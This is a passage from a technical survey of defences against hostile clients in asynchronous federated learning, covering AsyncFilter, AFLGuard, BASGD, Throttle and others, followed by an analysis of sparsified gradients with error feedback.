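In the example, the old gradient looks odd only when compared with fresh ones. Any other honest gradient from the same copy of the model would match it exactly. In *AsyncFilter*, Kang and Li (2024) build their filter on this observation. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with 500 clients and plotted the updates. Updates of equal staleness clustered around a common centre. Even when all clients had similar data, updates from different versions of the model differed more from each other than poisoned updates did from genuine ones.

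AsyncFilter therefore sorts updates by staleness and keeps a running average A_k for each group k. When an update ω arrives in round t, the server sets

A_k ← (t/(t + 1)) · A_k + (1/(t + 1)) · ω

and scores the update by its distance ‖A_k − ω‖, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A clustering algorithm then splits the scores into three sets. The server rejects the set with the highest scores, uses the one with the lowest, and holds back the middle one for later, since it may contain honest clients with unusual data. With only two sets, the server rejected too many honest updates and accuracy fell.

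The server filters gradients in groups rather than one at a time, because it needs many scores to divide them into three sets. In the experiments, it waited for 40 of 100 clients before filtering. The theorem shows only that an attacker who reverses its updates has a higher expected score than an honest client, provided that honest gradients don't differ too much from one another. It doesn't bound the error of the trained model.

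Kang and Li compared AsyncFilter with FedBuff, a server that averages a batch of updates without any defence. On CINIC-10, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but larger, with 20 hostile clients out of 100, AsyncFilter raised accuracy from 10% to 49% when the attackers reversed the gradient and from 26% to 53% under the "A Little Is Enough" attack. When Kang and Li doubled the number of attackers, accuracy with AsyncFilter under "A Little Is Enough" fell to 35%. On easier datasets, the filter sometimes lowered accuracy, for example from 86% to 83% on clothing images under the same attack. Small differences in these results mean little, though, because AsyncFilter scored 57% on CINIC-10 under one of the attacks and only 53% with no attack.

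The clustering always produces a highest set, so the server throws away some updates even when every client is honest. Attackers can also choose their group by waiting before they send. Kang and Li did not test this attack, but if few honest clients are, say, 17 updates late, a handful of attackers with that delay could determine the average the server judges them against.

*SecureAFL* also needs no trusted data and returns to Kardam's idea. The server calculates K from each client's own two latest updates and accepts the new one if K is no higher than the 80th percentile of all values recorded so far. It then combines the accepted update with estimates of what the other clients would have sent. But the server records each value before testing it, so rejected updates count towards the percentile too. If attackers send 40% of all updates and their values are higher than everyone else's, the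 80th percentile falls in the middle of their own values, and about half of their updates pass. Attackers could easily reach that share by flooding the server. In the experiments, a random client was picked for every update, so the effect of flooding could not show up. The paper's convergence bound also keeps an error floor, which includes the gradient noise and the differences between clients' data. Only the staleness term shrinks with the step size.

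Shen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting* that differences between clients' data and devices undermine filters that rely on past updates or on similarity. Paul, Roy and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates* that Kardam converges only to the neighbourhood of a flat point. Instead of testing gradients, they cap the effect of any single message.

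### The case for and against trusted data

Using trusted data adds little computation. In the Zeno++ experiments, the server processed 128 images every ten updates, an average of 12.8 per update, while the worker processed 128 for each update it sent. Collecting the data is the larger burden. Xie and colleagues set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 training images and suggest that a third party could supply such a set, or that trusted workers could upload some of their data with noise added for privacy. Fang and colleagues consider 100 examples a manageable number for a service provider to collect. For example, Google could collect typing data from its employees to protect the training of its phone keyboard.

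However, employees may not type like everyone else. Suppose the workers' data give the gradient x, with the minimum at 0, while the trusted data give x − 0.5, with the minimum at 0.5. At x = 0, the server's own gradient is −0.5. With r = 0.5, AFLGuard accepts only gradients between −0.75 and −0.25. It rejects the honest gradient, which is 0, and every gradient it accepts moves the model towards the minimum of the trusted data. With r = 1.5, it accepts gradients between −1.25 and 0.25. This range includes the honest gradient, but also false gradients more than twice as long as the server's own.

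Fang and colleagues tested such a mismatch by drawing half of the trusted images from a single class. The 2022 results in the table come from this test. AFLGuard had 26% error, the same as an undefended server when nobody attacked. Zeno++ had 41%, compared with 23% in the 2026 test, where the trusted images were a fair sample of the clients' data. The mismatch may explain much of this gap, though the two tests also differed in step size and number of updates. To tune r, Fang and colleagues used another 200 clean examples, sampled evenly from the clients' own data, which a federated server isn't supposed to see. They therefore needed more than 100 examples of the server's own choosing, and the additional ones would be harder to get.

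This is also the critics' main objection. Kang and Li argue that collecting data similar to the clients' data compromises privacy and may discourage people from taking part. *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024), which proposes a clustering method that needs no trusted data, also calls the assumption problematic for privacy. *SecureAFL*, co-written by AFLGuard's first author, Minghong Fang, now describes the need for a closely matching trusted dataset as often unrealistic. The server must also keep the dataset clean, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that AFLGuard may fail if someone poisons the data.

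A server with clean data still needs the workers, because a set large enough for checking gradients is far too small for training. On handwritten digits, training on the 100 trusted images alone gave an error of 21%, compared with 6% to 7% for AFLGuard, which also used the workers' gradients, whether or not a fifth of the workers were hostile. When half or more of the workers are hostile, comparing them with each other no longer helps, but the server can still use its own gradient to reject those that point the wrong way.

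## Can the server limit each worker's influence instead of testing its gradients?

The server can accept every gradient and limit how far any one worker can move the model, so it doesn't have to decide whether each gradient is true or false, as a filter does. It can clip each gradient, shortening it to some maximum length G if it is longer, so that it moves the model by at most ηG. But a worker that sends 1,000 clipped gradients can still move the model by 1,000ηG, so the server also has to limit how much influence a worker gains by sending more often.

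### One buffer per worker, several workers per buffer

*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2023) introduces BASGD, which limits each worker's influence without testing its gradients. The server keeps B buffers and assigns each worker to one of them. When a gradient arrives, the server adds it to the average in that worker's buffer and sends the worker the latest model. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server applies a robust aggregator to the B averages, takes one step and empties the buffers.

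A worker that floods the server with gradients can affect only its own buffer, so r hostile workers can spoil at most r buffers. With 2r + 1 buffers, each entry of the coordinate-wise median therefore always lies within the range of that entry in the clean buffers' averages. For 25 workers, 5 of them hostile, the server needs 11 buffers, each shared by two or three workers. The hostile workers can spoil five of these buffers, which may also hold the gradients of up to eight honest workers.

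More buffers tolerate more attackers but slow down training, because each step needs at least one gradient in every buffer. Workers A, B and C from the earlier example need 2, 5 and 9 seconds per gradient. With a single buffer, BASGD is the plain asynchronous server, which makes six updates in nine seconds. With three buffers, which tolerate one hostile worker, the server has to wait for C and makes one update. A synchronous server would be just as slow but would get only one gradient from A, while BASGD averages four, which is less noisy. If all of a buffer's workers stop responding, the server waits for a set time, then empties the buffers and redistributes the workers that still respond.

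Yang and Li prove that an aggregator that works in synchronous training also works in BASGD. Suppose that, in a run without delays, the aggregate ĝ always satisfies

E⟨∇f(x_t), ĝ⟩ ≥ ‖∇f(x_t)‖² − A

for some constant A, and that its expected squared length is bounded. Then the average squared gradient under BASGD is at most A plus terms that fall at least as fast as 1/√T. Staleness appears only in the terms that fall, so buffering adds no lasting error. The floor A comes from the aggregator, and it can be high. Yang and Li show that under a mild condition it is at most D², where D is the assumed limit on the length of the true gradient. If A were as large as D², the theorem would guarantee nothing.

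Another of their theorems covers the median and similar rules and doesn't require working out A. Its lasting terms grow with the number of parameters, and one of them contains the maximum delay τ_max. The τ_max term is probably an artefact of the proof, because each step moves the model by η times the aggregate, but the proof's bound on the bias from staleness leaves η out. If the term were real, it would contradict the rule that errors from staleness shrink with the step size.

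Both theorems require that the total number of hostile workers and honest workers more than τ_max steps late be at most r, so slow machines use up some of the tolerance for attackers. Otsuka and colleagues' objection to assuming a limit on delay is weaker against BASGD than against the plain asynchronous server, because BASGD's server can't take a step until honest workers have filled all the clean buffers. Attackers therefore can't make it take steps much faster than honest workers allow.

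In the variant BASGDm, each worker sends its momentum instead of its latest gradient. The theorem for BASGDm has the same form, and Yang and Li don't prove that momentum lowers A. Their evidence for momentum comes from experiments in which they trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and also ran a language task, with 30 workers that had artificial delays. They report that both BASGD and BASGDm did much better under attack than plain asynchronous SGD and Kardam. BASGD withstood attackers who know only their own gradients, but it needed momentum to withstand "A Little Is Enough" and inner-product manipulation, for which the attackers need the honest workers' gradients.

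### How buffering helps an attacker hide

Gradients in a buffered system come from different versions of the model, which makes false ones harder to detect. In *PoiSAFL*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on clothing images with 60 clients whose data were similar. They plotted the honest updates that reached the server in one round, and these were more scattered under buffered training than under synchronous training. A false update can therefore differ more from the average before it looks unusual.

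Pang and colleagues also point out that buffering makes slow clients more influential. A slow client contributes to very few of the updates when the server updates on every arrival, but to a larger share when each update combines contributions from many clients. Buffering therefore helps an attacker who controls only slow devices.

Their attack produces false models whose accuracy, confidence and distance from honest models all stay within the honest range. It got past defences that compare updates with each other, test them on trusted data, or reject models whose predictions have low confidence. They conclude that adding such defences to buffered training gives a "false sense of security".

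They also state that nobody had yet designed a defence for buffered training, which seems to overlook BASGD. BASGD doesn't need to recognize false updates, so an attacker gains nothing by evading a detector. But a robust aggregator's error grows with the disagreement among honest workers, which the attack exploits, so scattered honest updates would weaken BASGD too.

### Giving more weight to workers that have sent more

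A buffered server takes few steps, but Dahan and Levy's method lets the server take a step every time a vector arrives and still compare all the workers. The server stores each worker's latest vector and the number of updates, s_i, that worker i has sent. When a new vector arrives, it replaces that worker's old one, and the server aggregates all the stored vectors, weighting worker i's vector by s_i.

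Suppose two honest workers have sent 50 and 10 updates, and their latest vectors are 1.0 and 0.6. Three hostile workers have sent 10 updates each, and all send −5. The ordinary median of the five values is −5 because most of the workers are hostile. If each vector is weighted by the number of updates its worker has sent, the hostile vectors carry only 30 of the total weight of 90, so the weighted median is 1.0.

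The weighting can also help attackers. Suppose only two of five workers are hostile, but they have sent 100 updates each, while the three honest workers have sent 50, 10 and 10. The ordinary median would be an honest value, but the weighted median is −5 because the attackers carry 200 of the 270 units of weight. A worker gains weight by sending more updates, so a hostile worker can gain it quickly by flooding the server. The method therefore doesn't limit a flooding worker's influence, and instead assumes that λ, the hostile share of updates, stays below one half at every moment.

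The stored vectors come from different times, so ordinary momentum would mix in gradients from long-outdated models. Dahan and Levy avoid this with μ²-SGD (pronounced "mu squared"), an earlier method by Levy that uses two kinds of averaging. In the first, each worker corrects its average for the movement of the model. It computes two gradients on the same examples, g_new at the model it has just received and g_old at the one it received before, and then sets

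d_i ← g_new + (1 − 1/s_i) · (d_i − g_old)

On f(x) = x²/2, suppose each example has the gradient x + z, where z is noise. The noise cancels in g_new − g_old, leaving exactly the distance the model has moved, so d_i always equals the worker's latest x plus the average of all the noise it has drawn. After 100 updates, the variance of the noise in d_i is a hundredth of its initial value, and the 99 older gradients have not made d_i stale. For other losses, the correction is only approximate.

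The server keeps the second average, a weighted average of all models so far in which the k-th model has weight k. It sends workers this average instead of the latest model. After 1,000 updates, the newest model makes up only about 0.2% of the average. Because the average changes slowly, a worker's copy also goes out of date slowly.

For convex losses on a region of diameter D, the expected gap between the final loss and the lowest one is then of order

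(G_* · D + L · D² · τ̄ · √(1 + c)) / T + D · σ̃ · √(1 + c · n) / √T

where G_* is the length of the gradient at the best model in the region, τ̄ is the largest delay of any worker, averaged over the run, and c measures the error of the aggregator. Nothing in this bound stays behind as T grows, so there is no error floor. Dahan and Levy call the rate optimal.

Their best aggregator first takes a weighted median, then averages the vectors closest to it. Apart from a constant, its c is λ · (1 + λ/(1 − 2λ))². For n = 25 and λ = 0.2, c is about 0.36 and 1 + cn is about 10, so the attackers make training roughly ten times longer. With the weighted median alone, 1 + cn would be about 45. (The constant in their lemma is 60, so these numbers only show how the terms compare.)

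The noise σ̃ also grows when a worker's delay varies. Its square is 2σ² + 32D²K²σ_L², where σ_L measures how differently the gradients of individual examples change from one model to another, and K is the largest ratio between a worker's longest and shortest delay. Attackers can increase K by starting to flood the server in the middle of a run. In the earlier example of 5 hostile workers out of 25, sending ten times as fast raised the delay of honest gradients from 24 to 69, which makes K about 3 and K² about 8. The proof also assumes that the arrival of gradients is independent of the samples used to compute them.

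The method also takes a lot of computation and memory. Workers compute two gradients per update, and the server stores one vector per worker and aggregates them all each time a new one arrives. For 25 workers and a billion parameters, it stores 25 billion numbers.

Dahan and Levy tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a small network and up to 17 workers, 8 of them hostile. The hostile workers sent 30% or 40% of the updates. Weighted aggregators were consistently more accurate than unweighted ones. μ²-SGD generally did better than plain SGD but only about as well as ordinary momentum, so the more complicated averaging that the proof needs made little difference in these tests.

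### Counting only signs

Paul and colleagues limit every arrival to a fixed step in each parameter. Their method, FAR-SIGN, keeps a running average y_i of the gradients from each worker i. When worker i sends a gradient g, the server first moves the model using the existing average and then updates that average:

x ← x − α · sign(y_i)

y_i ← y_i + β · (g − y_i)

The sign of each entry is +1 or −1, so an entry of a billion moves the model no further than an entry of one.

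The averaging is necessary because a single noisy gradient can have the wrong sign. Suppose a gradient is −1 nine times out of ten and +19 otherwise. Its average is +1, but a server that used the sign of each gradient would step the wrong way nine times out of ten. Once the running average covers enough gradients, its sign is correct. Paul and colleagues shrink α faster than β so that the averages have time to follow the true gradient.

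Suppose a parameter has a positive gradient, and 12 of 51 workers are hostile. If all workers send equally often, 39 of every 51 arrivals lower the parameter by α and 12 raise it by α. The parameter still moves in the right direction, about half as fast as it would without attackers. Sending larger values doesn't help the attackers, so they can't create an error floor as long as honest workers' averages have the right sign. Near a flat point, noise could hide the sign, but the noise in the averages shrinks with β.

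Paul and colleagues prove that the model converges to the set of points with zero gradient, even when the loss isn't convex. The average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, falls as T^(−1/4+ε) for any small ε > 0. The squared gradient therefore falls almost as fast as 1/√T, the rate of ordinary SGD. The constant in front of this rate contains N · m^(3/2), where N is the number of workers and m the number of directions each one measures. If every worker measures every parameter of a network with a million parameters, m^(3/2) is a billion. The constant is this large partly because the theorem counts one entry per update, but the guarantee is still weak for large networks.

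The proof assumes that all workers have the same loss function and that the noise in a worker's gradient doesn't affect which worker reports next. It also assumes uniform arrivals, meaning every worker is equally likely to report next. Flooding violates this last assumption. If the 12 hostile workers each send more than 3.25 times as often as each of the others, they account for most arrivals, and the parameter in the example moves the wrong way.

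As a remedy, Paul and colleagues mention dividing each worker's step by the probability that the worker sends the next update. A worker that sends four times as often then moves the model a quarter as far each time, so it gains no extra influence. But the server has to know these probabilities. If it estimates them from past arrivals, a hostile worker could stay almost silent for a while to get large steps, then send a burst. An honest worker that sends one update in 10,000 would also get steps nearly 200 times larger than if all workers sent equally often, which makes training unsteady.

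The FAR-SIGN paper tested its method on handwritten digits with 51 workers, 12 of them hostile. It compared FAR-SIGN with a BASGD-style method with 25 buffers, trying six robust aggregators. In both methods, workers estimated slopes from small changes in the loss instead of computing gradients. The table gives the time to reach 85% accuracy and the highest accuracy. For the BASGD-style method, each figure is from the aggregator that did best on that measure.

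| Attack | Time, FAR-SIGN | Time, buffered | Accuracy, FAR-SIGN | Accuracy, buffered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 s | 417 s | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| "A Little Is Enough" | 70 s | 604 s | 86.2% | 86.6% |
| Random values | 35 s | 446 s | 88.6% | 87.5% |
| Constant values | 51 s | 480 s | 89.0% | 87.2% |
| Reversed signs | 120 s | 566 s | 86.9% | 86.0% |

FAR-SIGN was about 5 to 17 times faster than the best alternative. Much of the speedup comes from doing less computation, because each update handled 64 of the network's 79,510 parameters, while the buffered method reconstructed and aggregated complete gradients. The methods reached similar accuracy for a given number of loss evaluations.

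More importantly, the test had no delays and each update came from a randomly chosen worker, so it tested neither staleness nor flooding. Yet FAR-SIGN's purpose is to handle updates one at a time as they arrive. Without a correction for arrival rates, it should fail under flooding once more than half of the updates are hostile.

### Shrinking the steps of repeat senders

Throttle, by Otsuka and colleagues, reduces a worker's step each time it reports again. Training runs in rounds, and a round ends when every worker has reported at least once. A worker's first gradient in a round has weight 1/n, its second 1/q, its third 1/q² and so on, for some q above 1. Its total weight in a round is therefore never more than

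1/n + 1/q + 1/q² + … = 1/n + 1/(q − 1)

With 25 workers and q = 1.5, a worker's gradients get weights of 0.04, 0.67, 0.44, 0.30 and so on, and their total stays below 2.04 however many gradients the worker sends. The method approaches synchronous training as q grows and plain asynchronous SGD as q approaches 1.

At the end of each round, the server sends the current model to all workers and discards any gradients they are still computing. Every worker's first gradient in a round therefore comes from the same model, so the server can apply a robust aggregator to these first gradients. It uses centered clipping, which processes gradients one at a time and limits each one's distance from a reference point that the server fixes before the round. Otsuka and colleagues prove that no rule can be robust if it processes each gradient on its own without other information, such as a reference point.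 The server clips each worker's later gradients in the round to a fixed length.

The cap is weaker than it looks because it applies to each worker separately, and a worker's second gradient gets far more weight than its first. The slowest honest worker reports once and gets a weight of 0.04, while a flooding worker gets 2.04, 51 times as much. If all 20 honest workers reported only once per round, 5 flooding workers would hold 93% of the total weight.

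The convergence theorem limits neither the speed of hostile workers nor their share of updates. It requires that fewer than half of the workers are hostile, that all have the same data and that no honest gradient is longer than G. The average squared gradient is then of order

(c · δ · σ² + G² · |B|² / (q − 1)²) · θ

plus terms that shrink as training gets longer. Here |B| is the number of hostile workers, c is the constant of the aggregator, and θ is the number of rounds divided by the total weight of all updates, where the first gradients of a round count as 1 together.

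For 5 hostile workers and q = 1.5, G² · |B|² / (q − 1)² is 100G². The factor θ reduces this, but with 25 workers θ is at least 1/51, so the error term is at least about 2G². The theorem already assumes that no squared gradient exceeds G², so it guarantees nothing for these values. For q = 1.1, the error term is at least 10G².

Otsuka and colleagues used these two values of q, 1.1 and 1.5, in their tests against attackers. With the factor of 34 from the proof included, the error term can fall below G² only if q is above 20. A worker's third gradient then has a weight of less than 1/400, and the method is almost synchronous. The guarantee is therefore meaningful only when the method has lost most of the advantage of asynchrony.

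The proof also seems to need sample-arrival independence, which isn't among the listed assumptions, because it treats the examples behind the gradients that the server discards at the end of a round as typical.

### Testing the methods against flooding

The experiments support Throttle more strongly than its theorem does. Otsuka and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with 5 hostile workers out of 25 (or out of 20, in their detailed settings). In the flooding attacks, the hostile workers supplied 33%, 60%, 83% or 94% of all updates, sending vectors of length 10 that were either the same every time or random each time. Throttle was more accurate than BASGDm when the attackers repeated the same vector, even as their share of updates grew. It also beat μ²-SGD with a weighted geometric median under flooding and under the "A Little Is Enough" attack.

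A rough calculation shows why it can withstand the flood. In the tests, some honest workers were up to 15 times as fast as others. Suppose there are 15 honest workers, and in each round the slowest reports once, the next twice and so on, up to 15 times for the fastest. With q = 1.5, five flooding workers hold about 29% of the total weight, even if they send 94% of the updates. With q = 1.1, they hold about 43%. Clipping repeated gradients to length 1 also removed the advantage of sending long vectors. The robust aggregator had no effect on the flood, because its clipping distance was 100 and the false vectors had length 10.

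A hostile share of 60% or more violates the assumption behind μ²-SGD's guarantee, so the test shows how the method behaves without that guarantee. BASGDm used 11 buffers, and the attackers could corrupt only five of them. The aggregate can still lie anywhere within the range of the honest buffers, and an attacker who always pushes in the same direction can keep it near the edge of that range.

The Empire attack, a form of inner-product manipulation, gave the opposite result. The hostile workers sent −6 times the average of the latest honest gradients and supplied a third of all updates. Throttle reached 60% and 62% accuracy, compared with 96% for BASGDm and 94% for μ²-SGD.

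Noise may explain this. If the noise in an honest gradient is three times as long as the true gradient, the clipped gradient points mostly in a random direction, and only about 0.32 of its length is along the true gradient. The attackers send the reverse of an average over 15 workers, which is much less noisy, so about 0.79 of its length is directly against the true gradient. Honest workers with 71% of the weight and attackers with 29% then almost cancel. Workers that use momentum send less noisy vectors, so the attackers lose this advantage.

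Otsuka and colleagues expect that momentum and a better clipping radius would help Throttle here, although momentum wouldn't remove the main error term in their theorem. No method they tested did well against both the Empire attack and heavy flooding.

### What the limits cost when everyone is honest

Limiting each worker's influence barely reduced accuracy on handwritten digits, where all three methods reached about 99% without attackers. Otsuka and colleagues ran a harder comparison on a linear regression with 400 parameters and 40 honest workers. They gave every method 32,000 gradients, tuned each step size separately and replaced the robust aggregators with plain averages. The table shows each method's final gap to the minimum loss, relative to plain asynchronous SGD.

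| Method | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Throttle, q = 1.5 | 0.02 |
| Throttle, q = 1.1 | 0.05 |
| Plain asynchronous SGD | 1 |
| Synchronous SGD | 25 |
| BASGDm | 51 |
| BASGD | 65 |
| μ²-SGD | 133 |

BASGD, BASGDm and μ²-SGD did worse than synchronous SGD, so in this test they lost the whole benefit of asynchrony. Throttle did better than the plain method because it remained stable at step sizes three to six times as large. The test used only one small convex problem, so the ranking may differ for neural networks.

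In a second run, one worker slept for 100 times its computing time after each gradient, which hardly affected Throttle. But that worker still supplied 1.7% of all gradients, compared with 2.5% for an equal share, so it wasn't much slower than the others. A worker that took 100 times as long as the others would do more harm. With q = 1.5, a fast worker uses up 98% of its possible weight in the first 11 gradients of a round, so its other 89 or so would add almost nothing. A worker that never reports would prevent the round from ending.

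The four approaches compare as follows.

| Method | What limits a worker | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Largest test with attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASGD and BASGDm (Yang and Li) | It can affect only its own buffer | Hostile and very late workers together number at most r; bounded gradients | Converges to an error floor set by the aggregator | 30 workers, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and a language task |
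| μ²-SGD with weights (Dahan and Levy) | Nothing limits how often it sends | Convex loss; hostile share of updates always below one half; each worker's delay varies by at most a factor K; sample-arrival independence | Optimal rate, no error floor | 17 workers, small network on CIFAR-10 |
| FAR-SIGN (Paul and colleagues) | Each arrival moves a parameter by at most α | Fewer than half of workers hostile; same data; equal or known arrival rates | Gradient goes to zero, no error floor | 51 workers, small network on handwritten digits, no delays or flooding |
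| Throttle (Otsuka and colleagues) | Its weight per round is at most 1/n + 1/(q − 1) | Fewer than half of workers hostile; same data; bounded gradients; every worker keeps reporting | Error floor, which is above G² for the values of q in the tests | 20 or 25 workers, small network on handwritten digits, up to 94% hostile updates |

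## Do the guarantees survive when only part of each gradient is sent?

Sending a gradient can take longer than computing it. *The Convergence of Sparsified Gradient Methods* (Alistarh, Hoefler and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of AlexNet, an older image-recognition network. Computing each update takes a few milliseconds, and then every machine has to exchange about 200 MB of gradients. The paper cites experiments in which top-k sparsification, which sends only the k largest entries of each gradient, cut this traffic by a factor of up to 600 without losing accuracy, though only after extra tuning.

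With honest workers, the guarantees mostly survive, because error feedback turns the unsent entries into late ones.

### How a small entry gets sent

Suppose a worker's gradient is always (3, 1, 1) and it sends only the largest entry. Without error feedback, it would send the 3 every time, and the second and third parameters would never change. The missing part, (0, 1, 1), would be a bias that changing the step size would not reduce. With error feedback, the worker adds the unsent entries to its next gradient. The table leaves out the step size and breaks the tie at the third update in favour of the first entry.

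| Update | Gradient plus memory | Message | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 1) | 3 for entry 1 | (0, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 2, 2) | 3 for entry 1 | (0, 2, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 3, 3) | 3 for entry 1 | (0, 3, 3) |
| 4 | (3, 4, 4) | 4 for entry 2 | (3, 0, 4) |
| 5 | (6, 1, 5) | 6 for entry 1 | (0, 1, 5) |
| 6 | (3, 2, 6) | 6 for entry 3 | (3, 2, 0) |

From the seventh update on, the worker repeats a cycle of four messages: 6 for entry 1, 4 for entry 2, 6 for entry 1 and 4 for entry 3. These add up to (12, 4, 4), which is exactly the sum of four gradients, so the server receives everything, but some of it late.

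If an entry's gradient alternates between +1 and −1, its memory never exceeds 1, and the worker may never send it. Alistarh, Hoefler and colleagues point out that theorems for asynchronous training don't apply directly, because they need a maximum delay. But the unsent gradients almost cancel out, so the proofs can limit the size of the memory instead of the age of the gradients in it.

### Why 1% resembles a delay of 200 updates

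Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, write the method for a single worker as

p_t = e_t + η · g_t

x_(t+1) = x_t − u_t

e_(t+1) = p_t − u_t

where e_t is the memory and u_t, the message, contains the k largest entries of p_t. If the gradient has d entries, the worker sends a share r = k/d of them. The unsent entries are the smallest ones, so their average square can't exceed the average over all entries. This gives the contraction property:

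‖p_t − u_t‖² ≤ (1 − r) · ‖p_t‖²

For (3, 1, 1) and r = 1/3, the squared length of the unsent entries is 2, and the bound is 7.3. The squared length equals the bound only when all entries have the same size.

If no gradient is longer than G, the new memory is at most √(1 − r) times as long as the old memory plus ηG. For r = 0.01 this factor is 0.995, so the memory stops growing once the 0.5% shrinkage balances the newly added gradient. The paper's lemma puts the limit at

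E‖e_t‖² ≤ (4(1 − r)/r²) · η²G²

For r = 0.01, the memory's typical length is therefore at most 199ηG. In plain asynchronous training, a delay of τ updates lets the model move by at most τηG, so sending 1% of the entries resembles a worst-case delay of about 200 updates. The memory can be much shorter than this bound. For example, if a gradient has 100 equal entries and the worker sends them in turn, one per update, the worker's memory settles at about 57ηG.

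The convergence proof uses a corrected model, x̃_t = x_t − e_t, which includes the unsent entries. Substituting the three equations gives

x̃_(t+1) = x_t − u_t − (p_t − u_t) = x̃_t − η · g_t

The corrected model thus takes ordinary SGD steps, as the virtual model of Mishchenko and colleagues does for gradients still in progress. The only irregularity is that the worker computes g_t at x_t, which differs from x̃_t by the memory. Smoothness turns this distance into a bias of at most L times the length of the memory, and the central inequality gives

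average of E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + LηG² + 4(1 − r)L²η²G²/r²

(In the paper's theorem, the middle term is half as large.) The last term, which comes from compression, shrinks with the square of the step size, so there is no error floor.

However, this term can remain the largest for many updates. With L = Δ = G = 1, r = 0.01 and η = 1/√T, it is still about 4 after 10,000 updates, when the other two terms add up to 0.03. It falls to the size of their sum only after about 170 million updates. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues write that compression stops mattering after on the order of 1/r² updates, which would be 10,000 here. Their bound doesn't support this, but a later analysis does.

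The experiments used a different kind of compression, in which the worker sends the sign of each gradient entry and one common scale. With error feedback, this matched the accuracy of ordinary SGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with about 64 times less communication.

### One analysis for delay and compression

Stich and Karimireddy (2019), in *The Error-Feedback Framework*, replace the message in these equations with a general v_t, which stands for whatever the server applies:

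x_(t+1) = x_t − v_t

e_(t+1) = e_t + η · g_t − v_t

For a fixed delay, v_t is the step from τ updates ago and e_t holds the last τ steps. For top-k, v_t is the message u_t. To show how close the two cases are, the paper considers a worker that sends its whole memory with probability 1/τ and otherwise sends nothing. On average, this worker satisfies the contraction property with r = 1/τ, even though it sends every gradient in full, only late.

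By limiting the true gradients and the noise in the memory separately, they also avoid assuming a bound on gradient length. The average squared gradient is then of order

τLΔ/T + σ√(LΔ/T)

for delays, and the same expression with 2/r in place of τ for compression. Sending 1% again corresponds to a delay of 200. With L = Δ = σ = 1, and leaving out constants, the two terms are equal after 40,000 updates, which agrees with the order of 1/r².

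The paper proves these two results separately, so neither covers a compressed gradient that also arrives late. The compression theorem also applies only to a single machine. With several machines, each has its own memory, and the largest entries on one machine may not be the largest overall.

### Workers that choose different entries

Alistarh, Hoefler and colleagues illustrate the problem with two workers whose gradients are (−1001, 500) and (1001, 500). The sum is (0, 1000), so a server that received both complete gradients would change only the second parameter. But if each worker sends only its largest entry in absolute value, the server receives −1001 and 1001, which cancel, and the model doesn't change.

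To rule this out, they assume that the average of the workers' top-k selections is close to the top-k selection of their average. The difference must be at most ξ times the length of the average step, for some small constant ξ (xi). They measured ξ on two regression tasks and on an image-recognition network, where it was low and stable. They call the assumption necessary for a worst-case analysis.

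However, error feedback alone resolves the paper's example. If the gradients stay the same, each worker's second entry grows to 1,000 in the second round and 1,500 in the third. It then exceeds 1,001, so both workers send it. Together they deliver 3,000, the same amount that three rounds of complete gradients would have contributed.

In *Qsparse-local-SGD*, Basu, Data and colleagues (2019) prove convergence without the assumption. Their corrected model subtracts the average of the workers' memories, and they apply the contraction property to each memory separately, so it doesn't matter whether the workers choose the same entries. Instead, they assume a bound G on each worker's own gradients. In the example, these have a length of about 1,119, while the average gradient has a length of 500.

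The method also lets each worker take up to H steps on its own copy of the model before sending anything, which multiplies the limit on the memory by H. With H = 10 and r = 0.01, the equivalent delay grows from about 200 updates to about 2,000. The method reached its target accuracy while sending 15 to 20 times fewer bits than earlier methods, both on the image-recognition network ResNet-50, trained on the large ImageNet collection, and on a simple classifier of handwritten digits.

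Alistarh, Hoefler and colleagues proved two theorems to explain this method, but the theorems cover much less than what is done in practice. For losses like those of neural networks, they guarantee convergence only if workers send more than half of each gradient's entries, whereas practitioners send 1% or less. The researchers argue that real gradients are concentrated in a few large entries, so the contraction property understates how much of the gradient each message contains.

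The theorem for strongly convex losses allows workers to send any share of each gradient, but guarantees only that the model comes within some distance of the minimum. If M is the bound on gradient length and c is the curvature, this distance must exceed about 400M/c when workers send 1%. But the theorem's assumptions already place the model within M/c of the minimum, because gradients any further away would be longer than M. For any share below 8/9, the assumptions likewise place the model closer than the theorem guarantees.

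Richtárik, Sokolov and Fatkhullin introduced a different form of error feedback, EF21, in 2021. Each worker and the server keep identical copies of h, an estimate of that worker's gradient. The worker sends the k largest entries of ∇f_i(x) − h, where f_i is its own loss, and both sides add them to h. If the model converges, this difference shrinks to zero even when the workers hold different data. In the older method, the memory does not empty, because the workers' gradients differ and cancel only when averaged. The convergence proof for EF21 does not require a bound on gradient length or a limit on how much the workers' data differ, but it assumes that each worker computes exact gradients over all its data. Later versions add momentum to handle noisy gradients.

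### Sparse gradients that also arrive late

The asynchronous version of Basu and colleagues' method is asynchronous only in that workers may contact the server at different times. They all compute at the same speed.

Candela, Franzese and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Sparsified Asynchronous SGD*, allow staleness up to a fixed maximum. They prove a rate of 1/√T for top-k without error feedback, on losses like those of neural networks. Instead of using error feedback, they assume that the cosine between the sparse, stale gradient and the true one is always, on average, at least some μ > 0.

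This assumption excludes the cases where error feedback matters most. Suppose the first entry of each gradient is +10 or −10 with equal probability and the second is always 1. The true gradient is (0, 1), but a worker without memory always sends only the first entry, so the values the server receives average to zero and the second parameter never moves. A worker with memory adds up the second entries it has not sent and sends the total by the time it exceeds the first entry in size.

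The rate also depends strongly on r, the share sent, because its constant contains 1/(rμ)², which is 40,000 for r = 0.01 and μ = 0.5. In Stich and Karimireddy's analysis, by comparison, r appears only in a term that falls as 1/T.

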